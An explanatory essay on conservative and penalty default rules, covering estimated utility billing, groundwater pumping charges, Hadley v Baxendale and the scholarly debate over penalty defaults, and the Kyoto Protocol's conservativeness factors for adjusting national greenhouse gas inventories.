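# Conservative defaults as penalty rules: do they make parties report better data?

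## How an unfavourable default is meant to draw out information

When a water company cannot read a household's meter because the gate is locked, it still needs a figure for the month's use to send a bill. Some American cities use the household's highest month of the past year. A household that normally uses 5,000 gallons a month, but used 12,000 one dry July, then pays for 12,000 gallons in December. The easiest way for the household to avoid this is to unlock the gate so the company can read the meter.

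The company's substitute figure comes from a default rule, the value or term that applies when a party supplies nothing acceptable. Every scheme that relies on other people's data has one, even if nobody wrote it down. Craswell (1998) points out in *Contract Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of the subject, that a court that refused to enforce any incomplete contract would still be applying a default rule. A water company that bills nothing for an unread month has chosen a default of zero, which gives customers a reason to keep the meter reader out.

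Most utilities use a best-estimate default, meaning they try to estimate what the customer actually used. In *Estimating Utility Consumption*, the City of San Diego promises an estimate "as close as possible to the customer's actual consumption", and the rule in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Estimated Billing* (2014) ties an estimated bill to the customer's normal use for a corresponding period. These estimates will be wrong for individual customers, but the errors should roughly cancel over many bills.

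A conservative default is a substitute figure that deliberately errs against the reporting party, which is the state, firm or person who holds the data and must declare it. For example, a section of California's groundwater law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Water Code* (2025), lets a groundwater agency that has investigated a well set the amount pumped at anything up to the most the well could produce, and charge for that amount. If the well has a permanently attached meter, the law presumes the meter's record is accurate unless the agency establishes otherwise. A similar provision, Public.Law's *Water Code section 31144.79*, gives a water district the same power over wells for which nobody has filed a statement.

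A penalty default is set at a value a party would not want, so that the party will reveal information to escape it. Conservative defaults are defined by their value rather than their purpose, so only some of them are penalty defaults. A regulator adding up pollution, for example, might choose high default values only to make sure the total is not too low, without expecting anyone to measure better in response. Whether a conservative default also works as a penalty default depends on how parties behave, which cannot be determined from the wording of the rule.

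A penalty default differs from a fine for silence, which costs every silent party the same and leaves the regulator without a figure. The default supplies a figure and applies the ordinary charge to it, so the cost of silence depends on how far the default exceeds the true figure. Being billed for 12,000 gallons is a serious loss to a household that used 3,000 and a trivial one to a household that used 11,000.

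### From contracts to regulation

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term "penalty default" in their 1989 contract law article, *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. The standard advice at the time was that courts should fill a gap with the term most parties would have chosen, a "majoritarian" default. Craswell sets out the two economic arguments for this approach. If a contingency is so unlikely that nobody will bother to negotiate over it, the default will stay in place whatever it is, so it should be a good one. If negotiating is only inconvenient, a default that matches what people want saves them the trouble.

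Ayres and Gertner noticed that some rules of contract law do not fit this pattern. Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, quotes their description of defaults "purposefully set at what the parties would not want", which push parties to reveal information to each other or to third parties. They departed from the majoritarian rule because one side often knows something the other does not, and does better by keeping quiet. A buyer who would lose a lot of money from a late delivery is happy with a default that makes the seller liable for everything, because the buyer then gets the cover without paying extra for it. If the default does not provide that cover, the buyer has to ask for it. Their main example was Hadley v Baxendale, an English case of 1854 about a miller's lost profits.

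Craswell describes the effect as a kind of sorting. If the default remedy for a broken contract is small, buyers with a lot at stake have a reason to negotiate for more, and doing so reveals this to the seller. If the default remedy is large, buyers with little at stake come forward instead, hoping for a lower price. Sometimes nobody negotiates, and parties of different types accept the same default, which reveals nothing about them. Economists call this pooling.

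Craswell also describes the drawbacks of such defaults. Negotiating around a bad default takes effort, and people forget to do it and are then stuck with a term the lawmaker chose because it was bad for them. The lawmaker may misjudge which side is better informed. The information may also turn out to be useless, as when a mass-market seller learns each buyer's potential losses but cannot practicably adjust its prices or its conduct to them. In regulation it is usually easier to tell who knows more, since a factory is better placed than an agency to know what it emits, but the other objections apply in full.

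Karkkainen, an environmental lawyer, developed the idea for regulation. Ayres and John Braithwaite had suggested something similar in 1992 but, in Karkkainen's view, left it largely undeveloped. Karkkainen defines a regulatory penalty default as one that imposes harsh terms and so gives the regulated party a reason to propose an acceptable alternative. Ideally, the regulator approves the alternative only if it protects the environment at least as well as the default would. Karkkainen's model case is California's Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people of exposure to listed toxic chemicals unless they can show that the risk is insignificant.

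Karkkainen distinguishes two ways such a rule can force information. It can make a party disclose what it already knows, or make it find out something that nobody knew. The second matters more in environmental law, where the firm is often best placed to do the measuring but has never done it. It can also cost more, because handing over an existing record is cheap, while producing a new one may take instruments, staff and outside auditors.

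Political scientists have since stretched the term further. De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, use it for any unattractive outcome facing parties who fail to cooperate. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Its penalty default included threats of trade sanctions and European Union sanctions against member states that did not comply with data-reporting requirements. Those threats may well have produced data, but a sanction for not reporting is closer to a fine than to a substitute figure, so evidence that it worked would not show whether high estimates also lead parties to report.

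### The reporting condition

The incentive that a substitute figure creates takes one line of algebra. Let *x* be the party's true value, *D* the default, *t* the charge per unit, and *c* the cost of producing verified data, meaning the party's own figure supported by evidence that the regulator accepts. A party that reports pays *tx* + *c*. A party that stays silent pays *tD*. Reporting is cheaper when

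*t*(*D* − *x*) > *c*.

The left side is the overcharge the party avoids by reporting, and the right side is the cost of reporting. Rearranged, the condition is *x* < *D* − *c*/*t*. Every party whose true value is above *D* − *c*/*t* does better by not reporting.

In this invented example, the groundwater charge is $20 per acre-foot (the volume that covers an acre one foot deep), each well can pump at most 1,000 acre-feet a year, and keeping and certifying a meter costs $5,000 a year. Here *c*/*t* is 250 acre-feet, so with a default of 1,000 the cut-off is 750. The table shows the owner's net gain from reporting under three defaults.

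| True pumping (acre-feet) | Default 500 (the average) | Default 1,000 (the maximum) | Default 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +$1,000 | +$11,000 | +$16,000 |
| 600 | −$7,000 | +$3,000 | +$8,000 |
| 900 | −$13,000 | −$3,000 | +$2,000 |

With the average as the default, the heaviest pumper does not report and pays for 500 acre-feet instead of 900. Raising the default to the physical maximum ends that subsidy and gets the middle well to report. The heaviest pumper still does not report, because it would spend $5,000 to save $2,000. To get a report from every well, the regulator needs a default more than *c*/*t* above the highest true value, which here means charging for over 1,250 acre-feet from a well that cannot pump more than 1,000. A regulator may find that figure hard to defend as an estimate, and the California statute would not allow it, because it caps the figure at the well's maximum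 capacity.

So the parties with the lowest values report first, and those with the highest report last or never. This may not matter much for raising revenue, since the silent parties pay at least their share. But it matters a good deal if the regulator wanted to know about the heavy users in particular, because it can infer from their silence only that each one's value is probably between 750 and 1,000.

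Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2023), in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, find the same kind of cut-off in a fuller model, where firms can also change how much they produce. Each firm may certify its emissions and pay tax on them, or stay uncertified and pay tax based on the average emissions of the other uncertified firms. Firms cleaner than the cut-off certify. In this model, however, the default changes as firms certify. When the cleanest firms leave the uncertified group, its average emissions rise. The remaining firms then face a higher tax, and some that were content with the old default now want to certify too, a process called unravelling.

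Suppose that the wells' true pumping is spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 acre-feet. The default starts at the average, 500, and wells below 250 report. The default is then reset to the average of the remaining wells, 625, so wells below 375 now report, which raises the average to 687.5. The process settles at a default of 750 and a cut-off of 500, with half the wells reporting. That is twice as many as under a default fixed at 500, but fewer than the three quarters that would report under a default fixed at 1,000. If certification cost nothing, every well would eventually report; if it cost $1,000, wells below 900 would.

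Cicala and colleagues applied their model to methane from oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, where emissions differ enormously from site to site. Using the model rather than results from an actual programme, they estimated that a charge based on average emissions would cut methane by about 4 percent, that a tax on each site's actual emissions would cut it by 80 percent, and that their voluntary scheme would probably unravel completely. The US House of Representatives passed a voluntary version in 2021, but the final legislation contained a mandatory programme.

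### What the condition takes for granted

The algebra assumes that the party can find out *x*. A well owner who kept no records can install a meter for next year but cannot recover last year's pumping figure at any cost. For that year, *c* is effectively infinite, so the default only raises the charge.

An unfavourable default also depends on the regulator being able to check the reports it receives. If it cannot, the owner who pumped 900 acre-feet can send in a doctored log showing 300 and avoid $14,000 of the charge. A higher default makes any report, true or false, more attractive relative to silence. Without checks, a harsh default may therefore increase the number of reports while making the data worse.

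Finally, the regulator has to apply the default. If it does so only with probability *p*, and a silent party otherwise pays nothing, the cut-off falls to *pD* − *c*/*t*. With a default of 1,000 acre-feet, only wells below 250 acre-feet report if the chance of enforcement is one in two, and none report if it is one in four.

Karkkainen's account of American habitat plans shows the effects of a high *c* and a low *p*. The Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to harm listed animals, including by some changes to their habitat. Since 1982 owners have been able to get a permit by submitting a conservation plan that the government accepts. For years hardly anyone applied. A plan cost more than most owners expected to gain from it, approval was uncertain, and enforcement was so patchy that owners who went ahead without a permit would probably escape notice. Clinton's Interior Secretary, Bruce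 Babbitt, then made the permits central to federal policy, using the prospect of listing the California gnatcatcher, a songbird that lived on land developers in southern California wanted. By September 2001 there were more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres, and owners seeking approval had to produce species counts and detailed information about their land.

The harsh rule had been law throughout, which suggests that severity alone was not enough. But there is no comparison group, and Babbitt's department was promoting the plans as well as making the threat more credible, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the default. Some landowners thought the process looked like extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that the distinction is a fine one.

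### When the burden jumps at a threshold

In the well example, each extra acre-foot costs the same. Many rules instead impose nothing below a certain figure and a whole set of duties above it. A threshold where the burden jumps like this is called a notch. It gives people a reason to end up just on the favourable side, and an excess of reported values there is called bunching.

American environmental review has a notch of this kind. A federal agency must write a long impact statement if its project will have "significant" effects. Karkkainen describes how agencies routinely avoid the statement by adding protective measures that bring a project just under that threshold. These measures can benefit the environment, but the agency never writes the full study.

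A notch changes the reporting condition. If being over the threshold imposes a burden *B*, and the default puts every silent party over it, a party whose true value is below the threshold reports if *B* exceeds *c*. A party whose true value is above the threshold gains nothing from an accurate report, because it bears *B* either way. It gains only if its reported figure is below the threshold, either because it reduced its true value or because it counted generously in its own favour.

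Rules for artificial intelligence now raise this problem. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A model or its developer falls under extra rules when training compute exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. The developer has the records, and the regulator mostly depends on what the developer declares. If the regulator received no acceptable count, it could assume one above the threshold. Developers might respond with better measurements, or with figures slightly below the threshold.

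## Hadley v Baxendale and the dispute over penalty defaults in contract law

A flour mill in Gloucester could not run because its crankshaft had broken. The mill gave the shaft to the carriers Pickford & Company, whose managing director was called Baxendale, to deliver to engine makers in Greenwich, who needed it as a model for a new one. It should have arrived the next day, but Pickford's held it in London for several days and then sent it by canal, so it arrived a week after the mill handed it over. The mill's owners, the Hadley brothers, sued for the profits they lost while the mill stood idle.

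In 1854 the court decided that a carrier who breaks a contract owes compensation for losses that arise "according to the usual course of things" and for any others that both sides could be supposed to have had in mind when they made the contract. The Hadleys' lost profits fit neither category because their situation was unusual and, the judges found, nobody had told the carrier about it.

That finding was doubtful. According to *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract* (Bebchuk and Shavell, 1991), an employee of the mill had told Pickford's agent, a clerk, that the mill had stopped and that the shaft must go immediately. Faust, in *Hadley v. Baxendale*, calls the decision an "understandable miscarriage of justice". The customer in the leading case on the value of disclosure therefore apparently did disclose, but this did not change the outcome.

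Courts throughout the common-law world still follow the Hadley rule. French law has a similar rule, while German law starts from full liability. The Hadley rule is only a default, so a customer who stands to lose a lot can tell the carrier and negotiate for more cover.

### How the rule separates shippers

Bebchuk and Shavell modelled the case independently of Ayres and Gertner, and in more detail. In their example, a delivery is worth $50 to four shippers in five and $500 to the fifth, and the carrier cannot tell them apart. The carrier can spend $20 on a delivery for a 70 percent chance that it arrives, $30 for an 80 percent chance, or $50 for a 90 percent chance. Spending $20 is best for the $50 deliveries, and spending $50 is best for the $500 deliveries. A carrier that knows only the average value, $140, does best by spending $30 on every delivery, which is too much for most of them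 and too little for the rest.

Suppose disclosure costs $3 in total and competition keeps the carrier's prices equal to its costs, including the compensation it expects to pay. The table shows what each shipper gains under full liability and under the Hadley rule, which limits a silent shipper's compensation to $50. The figures for silence under full liability assume that all other shippers are silent too.

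| Rule and shipper | Stays silent | Discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Hadley rule, $50 shipper | $15 | $12 |
| Hadley rule, $500 shipper | $330 | $397 |
| Full liability, $50 shipper | −$8 | $12 |
| Full liability, $500 shipper | $442 | $397 |

Under the Hadley rule, a $500 shipper who stays silent pays only $35, but gets the lowest level of care and $50 if the parcel is lost. Disclosing raises the price to $102 and is still worth it. The $50 shippers say nothing, and the carrier can infer from their silence that they are $50 shippers.

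Under full liability, the $500 shipper does better by keeping quiet, because it pays $58 for a service that would cost the carrier $100 to provide properly. The $50 shippers are now the ones with a reason to speak up, since they are paying for other people's risks. In this example they do, so the carrier can still tell the two kinds of parcel apart, but four-fifths of its customers have to disclose instead of one-fifth. If disclosure cost the $50 shippers more than it saved them, the carrier would learn nothing.

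The Hadley rule can also lead shippers to disclose information that is worth less to society than it costs to disclose. A $500 shipper gains $70 by disclosing, before the cost of doing so. Bebchuk and Shavell put the social benefit of telling the shippers apart at $10 per shipper, or $50 for each one who has to disclose. If disclosure cost $60, these shippers would still disclose, at a net loss to society.

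The Hadley default gives too little to parties who stay silent, so the parties with the most at stake disclose their circumstances, whereas in the well example those with the lowest figures do.

### Adler's objection

The example assumes that each shipper knows exactly what a failed delivery would cost. Adler's *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (1999) drops this assumption. If a mechanic had restarted the Hadleys' mill, for instance, the late shaft might have cost them nothing.

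In Adler's version, a failed delivery gives low-risk shippers a 60 percent chance of losing $100 and high-risk shippers a 90 percent chance of losing $200. The law limits compensation to $100 for any shipper who discloses nothing. High-risk shippers would like cover for the second $100, but only they would ask for it. By asking, they reveal that they are more likely to claim the first $100, and the carrier charges them more for that too. If they keep quiet, they pay the same price as low-risk shippers, who in effect subsidise them.

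Geis (2005), in *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale*, gives an example in which high-risk buyers would gain $15.50 from better care and negotiating for it would cost them $10. On the earlier theory, they should disclose their risk. But disclosure also adds $7.88 to the price of their ordinary cover, so the total cost of $17.88 exceeds the gain and they stay silent.

In Adler's model, the riskiest shippers disclose first, which lowers the price for those who stay silent and makes silence more attractive. This is the reverse of the unravelling in Cicala and colleagues' model, where each firm that certifies makes silence more costly for the rest. The process in Adler's model may stop with only some high-risk shippers disclosing, and Adler doubts that a lawmaker could predict how many.

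Adler considers a remedy that pays every silent shipper the same fixed sum after a breach, whatever the actual loss. High-risk shippers would then get no subsidy from staying silent. But a shipper who had lost nothing could invent a breach to collect the money.

Ayres and Gertner, and Bebchuk and Shavell, published replies accepting that parties can pool on a penalty default in this way, but stressing that this is neither inevitable nor necessarily common. Adler, in *Hadley reprise*, agreed "emphatically", and said he had aimed only to show that penalty defaults are efficient in a narrower range of cases than people had thought. The exchange left open how wide that range is, which depends on facts about actual markets.

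### A simulation with pens, cola and cake

Geis reports that in 2003 the legal scholar Eric Posner argued that nobody could measure the quantities in these models, such as how much buyers value performance, or add up their combined effects. There was little data at the time. Geis cites a review of more than 500 law journals from 1985 to 2000 that found just 27 empirical articles on contracts.

Geis responded by using data from a marketing experiment in which 165 people bid for an ergonomic pen, 100 for a can of Coca-Cola and 100 for a slice of pound cake. After each bid, the experimenters drew a price at random, and the bidder had to buy at that price if it was no higher than the bid. This gives people a reason to bid what the item is worth to them. Geis used the bids to simulate 10,000 markets of 100 buyers for each product, and compared total welfare under the Hadley rule and full liability.

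The Hadley rule did better than full liability in almost 90 percent of the trials for pens, 89 percent for Coca-Cola and 83 percent for cake. But only the pen market worked as the theory of penalty defaults predicts, with a few buyers who valued the product very highly contracting for extra care. In the other two markets, the Hadley rule almost never separated high-value from low-value buyers, and it did better mainly because full liability often separated them badly. Under full liability, some low-value buyers did not think it worth speaking up, so sellers mistook them for high-value buyers and spent too much on them.

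The results also depended heavily on the assumptions. Geis tested Adler's argument by letting the chance of loss vary widely between buyers and rise with the value they placed on the product. The Hadley rule then did better in only 13.8 percent of trials. With wide variation but no link to value, the figure was 59 percent. Raising the cost of disclosure for high-value buyers from 5 cents to $5 lowered it to 7 percent.

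Only the valuations in Geis's simulations came from real people, and those people were bidding for cake, with no contract to negotiate. Geis had to assume the chance of loss, the cost of disclosure and how sellers respond. The simulations show that Adler's conditions can reverse the result, but not how often those conditions occur.

### Does contract law have any penalty defaults?

In 2006 the Florida State University Law Review gave most of an issue (*Volume 33, Issue 3*) to penalty defaults, including Posner's *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*. Posner's emphasis had changed since *Contract Remedies* (Posner, 1997), which explained the Hadley rule and similar limits on compensation as a way to encourage the injured party to behave in a "value-maximizing manner". The economist Eric Maskin asked whether penalty defaults have any theoretical rationale, leaving aside what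 the law does in practice.

Ayres answered Posner and Maskin in *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults*. According to its abstract in the Florida State University Law Review, Posner denies that contract law has any penalty defaults, and Maskin "seems to claim" that they are not efficient. Ayres had already clashed with Posner in a reply to the 2003 article, where he called it a "straw man" to suppose that leading scholars were using economics to predict what the law currently is.

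The Hadley rule is weak evidence for either side of the dispute over whether contract law contains penalty defaults. In Bebchuk and Shavell's example, four in five shippers are content with limited liability, so a court that only wanted to supply the term most people would choose would also limit liability. The same is true of Geis's pen market, where most buyers placed a low value on the product. The rule may make the minority reveal information, but that does not show that judges adopted it for this purpose. Bebchuk and Shavell note that legal commentators have mostly defended the rule as fair, because it spares people unusually large liability they could not have foreseen.

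Insurance law offers a clearer candidate. Courts read ambiguous wording in a policy against the insurer that wrote it, which gives insurers a reason to write clearly. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, considers this and related doctrines excellent examples of penalty defaults, but thinks they work poorly. The incentive to inform is weak because the penalty falls equally on all competing insurers, and their customers pay for it. If Boardman is right, Posner's claim is too strong, but the example does not support the view that penalty defaults work.

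The harshness of the default also matters. In his contribution to the 2006 issue, Oren Bar-Gill calculates the best limit on damages when buyers' losses vary continuously and sellers compete. If buyers can easily disclose their losses, the best limit is well above the average buyer's loss. That limit fully covers most buyers, so only those with unusually large losses have a reason to disclose them.

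Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott have a more basic objection, summarised by Curtis Bridgeman in the same issue, that contract law has very few default rules and that most so-called default rules are vague standards that do more harm than good. The Hadley rule is open to this criticism because a shipper cannot be sure in advance which losses a judge will consider usual. A regulator who publishes a default value in acre-feet or tonnes avoids this problem.

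### Why parties keep defaults they dislike

In the 2006 issue, Omri Ben-Shahar and John Pottow discuss why defaults are "sticky", meaning that parties stay with them even when another term would suit them better. They begin with the usual explanation, that negotiating a different term costs too much.

*Testing the Endowment Effect for Default Rules* (Marcin and Nicklisch, 2014) reviews research suggesting that a party may also avoid asking for a different term because of what the other side would infer from the request. People may also come to see what the default gives them as theirs, and demand more to give it up than they would have paid to get it. Korobkin tested for this bias in the 1990s by asking people to imagine that they were lawyers advising a client on a contract much like the Hadleys'.

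Marcin and Nicklisch ran a version with real money. Their participants played the sender and receiver of goods that might arrive late, with a probability that everyone knew. Under one rule the sender paid for any delay, and under the other the receiver bore the loss. The experimenters made one rule the default, then asked participants how much they would pay to change it or would accept to let it change. At the median, people wanted 1.31 times as much to give up a favourable rule as they would pay to obtain it. The ratio was 1.45 in a second version, designed so that nobody could gain by exaggerating. The gap did not shrink with practice, but it was smaller when more money depended on which rule applied. This suggests that people are more likely to move away from a harsh default than from a mild one.

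The experiment measured attachment to a default, but nobody had private information, so it could not test whether a default makes parties reveal it. Other results suggest that this attachment is not always important. Marcin and Nicklisch describe a bargaining experiment by Sloof and colleagues in which the default affected outcomes only because it applied whenever the parties failed to agree, and did not bias the parties' proposals. In a laboratory experiment by Zhang, nearly all parties tried to renegotiate after a shock made their contract a bad one, and most succeeded whatever the default remedy was. Renegotiation was unusually easy, however, because enforcement was free and both sides had the same information.

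Bebchuk and Shavell expect the Hadley rule to matter little when parties negotiate an elaborate contract, because they will settle liability anyway, and to matter more in the many routine transactions. But in a routine transaction the stakes are often small and the customer may not know the rule exists, so many people will probably keep a default they would have paid to change.

### What carries over to regulatory reporting

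Adler's argument does not directly apply to a regulator's default value, because a silent party pays according to a fixed figure, much like the fixed award Adler considered. As long as that figure is above the silent party's own true value, safer parties do not subsidize that party.

But Adler's point that one disclosure can reveal several things does carry over. A shipper who asks for extra cover also reveals a higher risk of ordinary losses. Similarly, a well owner who files a meter record to reduce a water charge may also be giving the neighbours evidence for a lawsuit. The reporting condition needs another term for this. If *k* is what the party expects to lose because others learn its figure, it reports only when

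*t*(*D* − *x*) > *c* + *k*.

In the earlier example, the owner who pumps 600 acre-feet gains $3,000 by reporting when the default is 1,000. But if neighbours whose wells have run dry could use the record to bring claims with an expected cost of $4,000, the owner is better off accepting the default.

Silence is also harder to interpret when *k* differs between owners, because the silent group may include moderate users who have some other reason to avoid scrutiny, as well as the heaviest users. Raising the default would persuade some of them to report, but the regulator could also reduce *k* directly by keeping the reports confidential or limiting how they can be used.

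## Kyoto Protocol adjustments to national greenhouse gas inventories

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty adopted in 1997, applied conservative defaults to whole countries. Most of the industrialised countries that joined accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, the first commitment period. Nobody can measure a country's total emissions directly, so each government estimates them in a national inventory. For most sources, it multiplies activity data, such as the amount of coal burned, by an emission factor, such as the carbon dioxide released per tonne of coal. A government that leaves out a source or uses an emission factor that is too low will seem closer to meeting its limit than it is.

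Teams of outside experts reviewed the inventories every year. If a team found a missing or faulty part and the government did not fix it, the team could replace that part with its own estimate, called an adjustment. The Protocol's members, known as Parties, adopted the rules for this in Montreal in 2005 as decision 20/CMP.1. The text appears in the *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006), published by the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The UNFCCC is the Protocol's parent treaty, and its secretariat runs the reviews.

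### A default meant as an incentive

UNFCCC's *Views from Parties on national systems, adjustments and guidelines* (2000) contains the proposals governments submitted while the rules were being negotiated. New Zealand wanted adjusted emissions to err on the high side, partly to protect the treaty and partly to encourage governments to build better reporting systems. Canada and the European Community made similar points. Australia did not want governments to leave the estimating to the reviewers, but insisted that adjustments "should not be punitive". The United States mainly wanted other Parties to be able to trust the totals. It suggested that a Party with "egregious" inventory problems might also lose access to emissions trading.

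Paragraph 5 of the final decision requires adjustments to be conservative for the Party concerned, so that they do not understate its emissions. According to paragraph 6, adjustments are also intended to give Parties an incentive to provide complete and accurate inventories. So the Parties meant adjustments to work as penalty defaults, although they did not use the term.

Canada had also suggested adjusting estimates that followed all the guidelines but were still too uncertain, and gave 10 percent as an example of the cut-off. But Decision 20/CMP.1 allows an adjustment only if the data are incomplete or the Party did not follow the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. A government can therefore avoid the default by using an approved method, even if its figure is very uncertain. This gives it a reason to follow the guidelines, but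 not always to measure more accurately.

### The chance to correct

Before calculating an adjustment, reviewers must let the Party fix the problem. Under the UNFCCC decision, they send the Party a list of problems within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date. The Party has six weeks to respond, and can provide revised estimates if the reviewers ask for them. If the problem remains unresolved, the reviewers have eight weeks to calculate an adjustment and draft their report. The Party then has four weeks to accept or reject the adjustment. If the Party rejects it, the Protocol's Compliance Committee decides.

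Reviewers call their list the "Saturday Paper", after the last day of the review week. *Final review under CP1 in 2014*, a training presentation for reviewers (Hanle, 2014), gives examples of what belongs in it. Reviewers should list a country that produces and refines oil but reports no methane from transporting it. They should also list an undocumented figure for livestock feed that lowers a country's manure emissions, because they cannot tell whether it is right. But they should not list an unjustified emission factor that is higher than the standard one, because it would not lead to an underestimate.

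Adjustments therefore correct errors in only one direction. An adjustment for a year in the commitment period should not produce a lower emissions figure than the Party submitted. If reviewers think a Party has overstated its emissions, they do not change its figure. Otherwise, a government could submit a careless overestimate and rely on the reviewers to lower it. The Party can still correct the figure itself, and has good reason to do so.

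The decision ranks five ways of making the basic estimate. The first choice is the IPCC's simplest standard method, with its default emission factors. If that is impossible, reviewers can extrapolate from other years, extrapolate using a related indicator such as population, infer the figure from another gas or source, or apply the average rate from similar countries. They use the Party's own data where they can and should not spend long looking for more. If only one component, such as the emission factor, is faulty, they replace only that.

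### Base years and commitment years

The Protocol set each country's limit as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The country's assigned amount, its total allowance for the five years, is five times that limit. According to the UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2013), Norway's base-year emissions were 49.6 million tonnes and its limit was 101 percent of that, so its assigned amount was 250.6 million tonnes.

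A higher base-year figure gives a Party a larger emissions allowance, called its assigned amount. Reviewers therefore adjust base-year emissions downwards and commitment-year emissions upwards. For a Party with a limit of 92 percent, each tonne that reviewers remove from the base year reduces the assigned amount by 4.6 tonnes, while each tonne they add to a commitment year uses up only one tonne of it.

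A base-year adjustment also became final once the Party had its assigned amount, and even a better estimate could not replace it after that. For a commitment year, the Party could submit a better estimate at any time up to the submission of its 2012 inventory, and that estimate replaced the adjustment if the reviewers accepted it.

Because base-year adjustments are final, governments have a strong reason to fix problems by the deadline but no reason to keep working on them afterwards. The rule for commitment years penalizes delay less but keeps the incentive in place longer. This rule works because a government can often reconstruct a past year's emissions from fuel sales or livestock records, unlike the well owner who never had a meter.

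### How the conservativeness factor works

To make an adjustment conservative, reviewers multiply their basic estimate, *M*, by a conservativeness factor, *CF*:

*M* × *CF* = adjusted estimate.

The factor depends on how uncertain estimates for that kind of source usually are. The decision groups sources into five bands and gives each band a single uncertainty value, *u*.

| Estimated uncertainty | Assigned value *u* | Factor for a commitment year | Factor for the base year |
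|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 7% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Over 10% and up to 30% | 20% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Over 30% and up to 50% | 40% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Over 50% and up to 100% | 75% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 150% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

These numbers come from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. This distribution suits emissions, which cannot be negative but can be several times higher than expected. The commitment-year factor is the 75th percentile of the distribution divided by the median. The base-year factor uses the 25th percentile instead.

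Suppose that *M* is the middle value, and that an uncertainty of *u* means there is only a 2.5 percent chance that true emissions exceed *M*(1 + *u*). On a bell curve, that point is 1.96 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(1 + *u*)/1.96. The 75th percentile is 0.674 standard deviations above the middle. Dividing 0.674 by 1.96 gives 0.344, so

*CF* ≈ (1 + *u*)^0.344.

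For *u* = 1.5, this is 2.5^0.344, or 1.37. The formula gives all five commitment-year factors after rounding, and its reciprocal gives the five base-year factors. The same calculation would work for other uncertain quantities, including training compute.

The top band has no upper limit, so the factor never exceeds 1.37. If a source had an uncertainty of 300 percent, the formula would give 1.61, but reviewers would still use 1.37. The default is therefore least conservative, relative to the actual uncertainty, for the least understood sources.

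### What an adjustment costs

Suppose a Party fails to provide acceptable estimates for two sources in a commitment year, and reviewers put each at 10 million tonnes before applying the factor. One is carbon dioxide from energy industries, such as power stations, which governments can estimate well from fuel records. The other is methane leaking from oil and gas operations, expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The table assumes a price of €10 a tonne, within the range at which European Union carbon allowances traded in those years.

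| Source | Factor | Adjusted estimate (million tonnes) | Excess (million tonnes) | Cost of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from energy industries | 1.06 | 10.6 | 0.6 | €6 million |
| Methane from oil and gas | 1.37 | 13.7 | 3.7 | €37 million |

If only the emission factor in the power-station estimate were wrong, reviewers would replace it and apply a conservativeness factor of 1.02, which would reduce the cost to €2 million. If the methane problem were in the base year, a conservativeness factor of 0.73 would remove 2.7 million tonnes from the base-year estimate. For a Party limited to 92 percent of its base-year emissions, this would cut the assigned amount for the five-year commitment period by 12.4 million tonnes, worth €124 million.

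These figures cover only the conservative part of the adjustment. A government that left out a source of 10 million tonnes undetected would save €100 million a year. Reviewers could remove that saving with a best estimate of the missing emissions, without any conservativeness factor. So even if governments filled gaps in their inventories because they feared an adjustment, that would not show that the adjustment had to be conservative.

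The excess is also measured against the reviewers' estimate, while the government's incentive depends on its true emissions. In the reporting condition, *D* is now *M* × *CF*. If *M* is a fair estimate of the median, about one Party in four will have true emissions above the 75th percentile. Such a Party, if it knows or suspects this, does better by leaving the gap and accepting the adjustment. For the methane source, the mean of the distribution is about 12 percent above *M*, so the adjusted figure exceeds true emissions by an average of about 2.5 million tonnes instead of 3.7 million.

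If reviewers think a Party's true emissions are probably higher than the adjusted estimate, they can use another approach and explain why. But they have eight weeks and are not supposed to generate new national data, so they may not know whether the estimate is too low.

The factors also have little effect on small countries. Liechtenstein's base-year emissions were about 229,000 tonnes. If it failed to report a source that made up 1 percent of that amount, the highest factor would add about 850 tonnes to its total. Those tonnes would be worth €8,500, and a proper study of the source could easily cost more.

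Governments also valued a tonne differently. Parties' total emissions in 2011 were 22.3 percent below their base-year level, largely because of economic changes in the former Soviet Union and central Europe. A country with plenty of spare allowances would lose only what it could have earned by selling or saving them.

### How often reviewers made adjustments

If the incentive worked perfectly, reviewers would never have to make an adjustment. Few adjustments could therefore mean that the incentive worked, but they could also mean that the inventories were already good or that the reviewers missed their faults.

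UNFCCC's *Final Compilation and Accounting Report for the first commitment period* gives an account for each Party. But there does not seem to be a published total of the adjustments that reviewers applied to the 2008 to 2012 inventories, or of the problems that Parties settled with revised estimates. Reviewers have applied adjustments since then. Climate Case Chart's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, part of a database of climate cases, lists a compliance case against Kazakhstan that involved adjustments for three gases in its 2017 submission.

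The best available figure is in UNFCCC's *Annual report on the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2010). By November 2010, the secretariat had published 38 reviews of Parties' initial reports, and 35 of them contained no unresolved "questions of implementation", meaning possible breaches of mandatory rules. The secretariat said this was because the Parties had been able to resolve potential problems during the review.

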